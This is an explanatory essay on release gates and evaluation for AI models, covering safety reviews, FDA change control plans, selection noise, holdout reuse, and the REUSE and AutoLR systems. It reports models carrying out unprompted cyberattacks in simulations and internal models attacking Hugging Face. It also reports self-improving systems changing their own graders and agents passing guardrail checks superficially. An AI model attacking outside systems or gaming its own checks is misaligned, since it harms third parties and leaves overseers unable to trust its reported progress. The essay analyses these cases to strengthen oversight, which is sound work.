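Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards for the most severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, so the group can't block a release by itself. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves some discretion over when to involve it.

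Leaders need some power to override, because a check can be faulty and a delay can do harm. Fixing a security hole, for example, may justify accepting slightly slower responses. But an override should leave a record. A useful one for the GPT-4o launch might have read as follows (the entries are invented, apart from the objection and the reason):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objection | Some expert testers feel that the behaviour is slightly off |
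| Evidence missing | No test of whether the model agrees with users too readily |
| Decision and reason | Launch, because A/B results are good |
| Person responsible | Named executive |
| What would reverse it | Agreement with false claims more than five points above the baseline |
| Next review | 48 hours after release to 5% of users |

Filling in the second row would probably have prompted someone to write the missing test, and the team could then have checked its vague doubt instead of ignoring it or obeying it. A team could write 200 prompts in which a user states something false and count how often each version agrees. If the baseline agreed with 20% and the candidate with 35%, the difference would be more than three standard errors. That would be strong evidence of a regression, obtained with a day or two of work.

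The record should cover overrides in both directions, including candidates that passed every check but were held back. After a year or two, the team can see whether its overrides tended to be right, and whether the same few people or the same launch deadlines account for most of them.

Outside evaluators can help because they use different tests and don't gain from a launch. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations at significantly higher rates than two earlier models, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI had released the model 25 days earlier. AISI had contributed an alignment evaluation to the model's system card, so OpenAI already had some of AISI's findings when it decided to launch.

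Outside results can also disagree with the developer's own. thezvi reports that OpenAI's broader tests of biological capability showed a slight fall from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while a separate evaluation by Sequitur Research found large improvements. Greater biological capability means greater risk, so a company relying only on its own tests might have underestimated the danger. Evaluators can disagree for ordinary reasons, such as using different tasks, and a disagreement should lead to further testing before anyone decides which result to rely on.

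None of this gives the evaluators a veto. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies often include conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight, but each developer sets its own terms. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside verification. Such an order would turn an advisory check into one that can block a release, and someone would then have to decide which verifiers qualify and what they must test.

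### Agreeing on changes in advance

US law already lets an outside regulator, the FDA, set the terms for updates to AI medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That rule suits a metal implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

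The FDA's December 2024 final guidance for AI software divides a plan into three parts. The examples below are for an invented program that flags possible bleeding on brain scans so that radiologists read those scans first.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain with images from additional scanner models |
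| Modification protocol | How it will handle data, retrain, test and release each change | Test on 1,500 scans with bleeding that were kept out of training |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | Gains on new scanners might come with losses on old ones |

Suppose the protocol sets a margin of two percentage points for the share of bleeds detected overall, and five points for each type of scanner. The manufacturer retrains the program and tests both versions on the same scans:

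| Scans | Number | Change in bleeds detected | Lower bound | Must be above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,500 | +0.8 points | −0.2 | −2 | Pass |
| Oldest scanner type | 300 | −4.0 points | −6.3 | −5 | Fail |

The program has improved on average, but a hospital with old scanners could miss more bleeds. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It can retrain and try again, or apply to the FDA for permission to do something the plan doesn't cover. It can't widen the margin to seven points after seeing the result and still claim to be following the plan.

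This is a promotion gate like one a company might write for itself, except that an outside authority examines the margins before any results exist, and releasing a change that doesn't follow the plan can break the law. A manager under pressure to ship therefore has much less room to reinterpret the rule.

The impact assessment would also have been relevant to GPT-4o. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider how changes affect one another and what they do together. OpenAI's changes had each looked good alone, and the company suspects that combining them caused the trouble. Having to write down the combined risks might have led someone to ask what users tend to reward, though not necessarily to reach the right answer.

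A plan also can't protect against a fault that neither the manufacturer nor the FDA foresaw. Other rules cover unforeseen faults, including a duty to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Plans also work best for a product with a narrow purpose, because people can agree on what it should do. A program for detecting bleeds has such a purpose, but people use ChatGPT for everything from tax questions to grief. Koyejo notes in *Compass and certificate* that certificates exist in narrow regulated fields such as medical devices and aviation, but that nobody has a general one for open-ended AI systems. A developer could still write a plan for one use at a time, starting with the uses where mistakes do the most harm.

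### Inconsistent vetoes and the cost of delay

Human judgement can be inconsistent, since two experts may disagree about the same model and one expert may change their mind from week to week. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidates have a serious hidden regression, and an expert objects to 60% of the bad candidates and, wrongly, to 15% of the good ones. If each objection were a veto, the team would block six bad candidates and about 14 good ones.

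The team can improve on this by having three such experts test every candidate separately and blocking a candidate only when at least two of them object. It would then stop about 6.5 of the bad candidates and 5.5 of the good ones. This assumes that the experts make independent mistakes. They may share a blind spot, as OpenAI's testers perhaps did when nobody asked them to look for sycophancy, which would make the improvement smaller.

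If every expert objection automatically blocks a release, the team also never finds out which objections were mistaken, so it can't learn how good its experts' judgement is. It is usually better to delay the release briefly and test the specific objection, as with the 200 false claims above. The result shows whether the expert was right, and the team can reuse the test on the next candidate.

Delay has a cost as well, because most updates are presumably improvements and users have to wait for them. Suppose a good update gives each user a daily benefit of b and a bad one does daily harm of h. The team can release to everyone at once and withdraw a bad update after four days, or release to 5% of users for a week first. The second plan reduces the harm of a bad update from 4h to 0.35h per user (5% of seven days), but delays a good one by a week for 95% of users, at a cost of 6.65b. If one update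 in ten is bad, staging is worthwhile when

0.1 × (4 − 0.35)h > 0.9 × 6.65b

which means that h must be more than about 16 times b. That is a demanding condition for a small change in formatting, though easy to meet for a model that may encourage people to make impulsive decisions. Cutting the first stage to two days lowers the ratio to about four, if two days are enough to notice the problem. They were enough for GPT-4o with every user exposed. A slow effect, such as growing dependence on the model, would need a longer stage, so the length should depend on which losses the team fears.

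### Internal learning and public release

A stricter gate isn't always better, because a team also needs to try things. Koyejo distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to show whether a change is going in the right direction, and using it as a certificate that a system is ready. When researchers built new versions of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. The old scores overstated the models' accuracy but still showed which models were better, which is enough for a researcher choosing the next experiment.

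The consequences of a mistake differ too. Koyejo argues that researchers who misread a benchmark during development usually lose a training cycle, so the loss falls on the people who took the risk. If a company releases a system that isn't ready, it harms people who had no part in the test. A team might therefore let a promising candidate continue to the next experiment on weak evidence, but reserve large samples, outside evaluators and the power to block for the release decision. Jain made a similar distinction, telling AFP that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships.

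This argument is weaker for agents, because testing them internally can harm outsiders. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity exercise, and Mint reports that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. Afterwards, the company paused certain training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

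How certain a team must be before a change passes a gate should therefore depend on who could be harmed and whether the team can undo the harm. Whether the model is only used internally is a rough guide to this. A model that writes answers for researchers to read can move forward on a hunch. One that can run code and reach other organisations' computers first needs strong evidence, or a restriction that reduces the need for it. OpenAI has chosen to restrict its most advanced models, which it now trains without live internet access.

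## What happens when the same gate is used many times

A gate that passes a useless candidate 5% of the time may be accurate enough for a single decision. But a team that tests 20 useless candidates a month will promote about one of them each month, and software that proposes and tests its own changes can get through 20 much sooner. Over many decisions, the team can record a long series of apparent improvements without the system getting any better.

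### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose 20 candidates are all as good as the baseline, and the gate measures each one's difference from the baseline with a standard error of one point. The highest-scoring candidate will, on average, appear 1.9 points better than it is. This selection noise arises even when every measurement is fair, because the team picks the candidate after seeing the scores.

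If the team promotes the winner and tests 20 more candidates against it with new measurements, the same thing happens again. The table shows the totals after ten such rounds, for candidates that match the current version and for candidates half a point worse.

| True quality of each candidate | Apparent gain per round | Total apparent gain | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the current version | 1.9 points | 19 points | None |
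| Half a point worse | 1.4 points | 14 points | 5 points worse |

In the second row, the team has promoted ten regressions and recorded each as an improvement.

A team might instead keep the winner's old score as the one to beat. The apparent gain then grows more slowly, because each new candidate must be luckier than the last winner. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates the effect of testing useless proposals one at a time and promoting any that beats the record. After 99 proposals, the system will have promoted about four, and its recorded score will have risen by about 2.5 standard errors.

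An inflated score also blocks real improvements. If the current version's recorded score is 1.9 points too high, a candidate that is truly one point better has only about a 19% chance of beating that score. Retesting the winner on new tasks before promoting it fixes both problems, because the second score was not used to choose the winner.

### How a fixed test set leaks its answers

Reusing the same tasks creates a further problem, even if the developer never sees them. Imagine a test of 100 true-or-false questions and a gate that promotes any version that scores higher than the last. The developer learns only whether each version was promoted. They can change the answer to one question and submit the result. If the new version is promoted, the new answer is right, and if not, the old one was. After 100 submissions, the developer can have a perfect score without knowing the subject any better.

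*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that doesn't depend on such small steps. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. With 4,000 yes-or-no questions and 400 random submissions, the vote would get about 57% of the test questions right, but still only 50% of any others. Again, the attacker only needs to know whether each submission passed.

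Few developers would do this deliberately, but a program that tries hundreds of variants and builds on those that pass follows a similar procedure and may gradually fit the test.

In practice, reusing a test often does less damage than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and found little sign of overfitting. They suggest that people get little information from a test if they use it only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best. This is more reassuring for a team with a few careful engineers than for one whose agents test thousands of changes.

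### Two remedies from 2015

In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a way to answer many questions from the same held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The algorithm also stops answering once the analyst has used up a budget, as *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains.

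According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of questions that n held-out items can support grows in proportion to n if each answer guides the next question, and in proportion to n² with the reusable holdout.

The Ladder is simpler and closer to a promotion gate. It compares each submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by at least a set step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the best score. In the true-or-false example, a step of three points would stop the developer who changes one answer at a time, since each change moves the score by only one point.

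Blum and Hardt show that the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test items. For the Ladder, the error is at most about (log k / n)^(1/3), ignoring constants. Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten and the second by only 1.3.

This protects the accuracy of the best score, but it doesn't guarantee that every promotion was an improvement.

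### REUSE

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) aims to provide that guarantee for AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. It defines a promotion as false if the true improvement, across all the tasks the test set is meant to represent, is zero or less. A team can also require a larger minimum improvement.

Their procedure, REUSE, works as follows:

1. The team draws a random evaluation set once and keeps it out of development.
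2. In each round, a proposer (here a language model) suggests K candidates, using only development data and past decisions.
3. REUSE counts the evaluation tasks that only the candidate solves and those that only the current version solves. If the two versions were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a fair coin toss. REUSE calculates the chance of the candidate winning at least as many tosses as it did.
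4. A candidate passes if this chance is below the round's error allowance. If several pass, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain.
5. REUSE tells the proposer which candidate it promoted, if any, and nothing else. For later audits, it adds a cautious estimate of the gain to a running total.

The allowance for each comparison in round t, after p earlier promotions, is

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

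where α is the acceptable chance of any error in the whole run and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds. REUSE divides δ between the test in step 4 and the cautious estimate in step 5.

The formula works because the proposer can learn about the evaluation set only through decisions. With one candidate per round, each decision has two possible outcomes, so ten decisions can turn out in only 1,024 ways. Given any one sequence of decisions, the proposer's next suggestion does not otherwise depend on the evaluation set. REUSE can therefore correct for every comparison that might have happened, much as the Bonferroni correction does for a fixed list of tests.

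The drawback is that the test becomes stricter over time. The next table shows Sun and colleagues' approximation for an α of 5%, eight candidates per round, and versions that differ on 12% of tasks.

| | Round 1 | Round 50, after three promotions |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance per comparison | 0.0016 | 0.000000000000013 |
| Smallest gain it reliably detects, 2,000 tasks | 2.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Smallest gain it reliably detects, 10,000 tasks | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |

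In return, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a true improvement, however the proposer adapts. This guarantee depends on two assumptions. The evaluation set must be a random sample of the real tasks that played no part in development, and it must affect the search only through REUSE's decisions. A public benchmark that may have been in the model's training data violates the first assumption. An engineer who looks at the failed tasks and suggests a fix violates the second.

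### How REUSE performed

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a modest problem, predicting the type of forest cover on a plot of land. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed changes to a conventional prediction program for 200 rounds. The researchers ran each promotion rule 30 times and used 50,000 unseen examples to judge whether promotions were false. These are four of the eight rules, with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples:

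| Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | True final gain | Amount the test set overstated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best scorer | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 0.31 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

When the system simply promoted the best scorer, nearly one in five promotions was false. But this rule reached the same final accuracy as REUSE, so the false promotions did little lasting harm to accuracy. They could matter more in a product where each change also adds code to maintain or puts other qualities at risk.

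REUSE's large advantage over the Bonferroni correction is harder to explain. Bonferroni allows each of the 1,600 possible comparisons an error probability of about 0.00003. With eight candidates per round, REUSE is more lenient only before its first promotion, and for at most the first nine rounds. It may have benefited from early gains, or from using development data to choose a single candidate before each test. The procedure permits that choice, and testing one candidate allows a larger δ. With 10,000 examples the gap nearly disappeared, at 7.19 points for REUSE and 6.90 for Bonferroni.

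Sun and colleagues recognise that one prediction task is a narrow basis for conclusions about coding agents or language models. REUSE also checks only one measure, and they leave safety and cost to future work.

### AutoLR

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes an automated gate in commercial use. The system improves recommendations in DASHEN, a gaming-community app from the Chinese company NetEase. Language models propose and write changes, and fixed software trains and scores the results.

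AutoLR discards any candidate that worsens a guardrail metric by more than that metric's margin. If a remaining candidate raises a combined score by at least a set threshold, AutoLR marks it KEEP and adds it to the baseline, the code that later experiments build on. If the gain is slightly smaller, AutoLR marks the candidate PACK and stores it without changing the baseline. Engineers still choose which candidates to try on users, and human reviewers decide on full release.

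The logs contain 1,586 completed evaluations, of which AutoLR kept about 70.

| | Standard feed | Video feed |
|---|---|---|
| Marked KEEP | 3.82% | 5.03% |
| Marked PACK | 12.58% | 7.35% |
| Gain of at least 0.001 in the combined score | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Evaluations with a recorded threshold | 480 | 0 |

A single run was enough to earn KEEP, so the low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean the gate was strict. AutoLR can raise its threshold to allow for run-to-run noise, but NetEase had turned this feature off. Zhang and colleagues warn of a "KEEP ratchet", in which a lucky result becomes the new baseline and distorts every later comparison.

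AutoLR did not measure how many of the kept changes would fail to reproduce, and that number depends heavily on the noise. Suppose all 1,586 changes were useless and the threshold was 0.001. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0003, about one change would have passed by luck. At 0.0005, about 36 would have passed, half the number AutoLR kept.

The missing thresholds make the history harder to interpret. In the video feed, about 66 candidates gained at least 0.001, but AutoLR kept only 39. The others may have failed a guardrail or faced a higher threshold, and the records don't show which.

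There is also evidence of real progress, as nine release reviews reported gains in A/B tests, including a 1.41% increase in time spent on content. These results cover only the candidates that engineers selected, and the surviving records don't fully link them to the original evaluations. Still, because of the human checks, the ratchet's immediate harm is probably wasted experiments rather than worse recommendations for users. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a promising result before it changes the baseline, and refusing KEEP when nobody has measured the noise.

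### When the gate itself changes

A gate can also give different results because its graders have changed. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that interviews job candidates for a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews. One who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the reviewer who had been there from the start.

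From 9 May to 10 August, the average score rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.48. A stricter reviewer had joined, which hid most of the gain. A more lenient reviewer could have hidden a decline in the same way.

The new reviewer was much stricter about delays, about equally strict about frozen video, and more lenient when flagging critical failures, so subtracting a fixed amount from one reviewer's scores wouldn't make the two comparable. To tell differences between reviewers from changes in the agent, a team needs at least two people to score the same part of every batch. The same applies to a language model used as a judge, because a new version is in effect a new reviewer.

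The study may also include a case of a gain hiding a regression. After an update in April, the overall quality score rose by 0.20 standard deviations while the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. This comparison covers only four batches, and a fault in the recording system may have caused some of the apparent failures.

A gate's results go out of date even if the gate stays the same. Zara's measured quality changed between recorded updates, perhaps because someone made a change without logging it, the model supplier changed something, or the mix of candidates was different. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new ratings (with an uncertainty range of 1 to 21 weeks), the firm could no longer rule out a change as large as the one in April.

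A self-improving system may change its own grader. Chen and colleagues examined 90 papers that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of these, the system changed its own grader, rubric or tests. Eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference for the changes, so a higher score could just mean easier grading.

Chen and colleagues also recorded how the papers guarded against the other problems in this section:

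| Reported practice | Share of the 90 papers |
|---|---|
| Final evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% |
| Promotion rule that allows for noise | 19% |
| Two or more complete runs with a separate evaluation | 22% |

These figures are probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the coding, and in a random sample that people checked, the first figure was 45% and the last was 14%. A paper may omit a check that its authors carried out, but most of these papers give readers little basis for judging whether a second run would produce the same gains.

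### Guardrails that become targets

Repeated use weakens guardrails too, so adding more checks doesn't stop a gate from becoming less reliable. A candidate whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer submits 20 small variations of it and each gets a new, independent measurement, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Small permitted losses can also add up. In the running example, the margin for traceability is three points. If five candidates in a row each lose two points and pass, traceability falls from 95% to 85%, the same drop that made the gate reject a single candidate. The team can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, such as the one in use at the start of the year, and limiting the total loss.

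Goodhart's law applies to guardrails as well as target metrics, because a guardrail becomes a target once developers know that failing it will block their work. AutoLR's agents, for instance, receive a list of the protected metrics with each task. The list helps them avoid damaging those metrics, but it also shows them which numbers they have to satisfy. If a traceability check only requires a link, an agent can pass by attaching one to every change, whether or not the link explains anything.

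Hidden tasks don't help if the hidden test shares the guardrail's weakness. Suppose a model judge gives long answers two extra points, and the system learns to write longer answers. The judge will give those extra points on hidden tasks too. Chen and colleagues show that a different judge with half the bias would still overstate the gain by one point. A team therefore needs to check some guardrails occasionally by another method, such as having a person open 50 of the links.

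### What it costs to protect a test

A team can protect its tests with fresh tasks, hidden checks or a limit on how often anyone uses them.

| Method | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks for each decision | Fitting to tasks from earlier rounds | Writing and checking many new tasks |
| Hidden tasks, with only the decision revealed | Most leakage from a reused test | Developers can't see what failed |
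| Limited number of uses | Gradual leakage and repeated attempts to pass | Fewer candidates reach the final test |

To compare how many tasks each approach needs, suppose a team wants to make ten decisions with at most a 5% chance of any false promotion and a 90% chance of detecting each two-point gain. As in the earlier calculations, the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the team uses fresh tasks for each decision, it can test each one at the 0.5% significance level, which takes about 6,000 tasks per decision, or 60,000 in total.

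With one hidden set for all ten decisions and one candidate per decision, the decisions could involve 1,023 different comparisons. Testing each at 0.05/1,023 takes about 10,700 tasks in total. That is less than a fifth of the number needed with fresh tasks, provided that nobody sees the scores or the failed items. Twenty decisions would take about 134,000 fresh tasks or about 17,500 hidden ones.

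When results are hidden, a developer who learns only that a candidate failed doesn't know whether to fix its reasoning, its formatting or a broken tool. So the team needs a separate development set whose results everyone can study. The team can screen 20 candidates on that set, then send only the best one to the hidden test. Selection noise will still inflate the winner's development score, but not its score on the hidden test.

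A hidden set also becomes outdated as users bring new kinds of work. When the team replaces some of the tasks, it should rerun the current version on the new set. It can then release the retired tasks to developers so they can see what their candidates got wrong.
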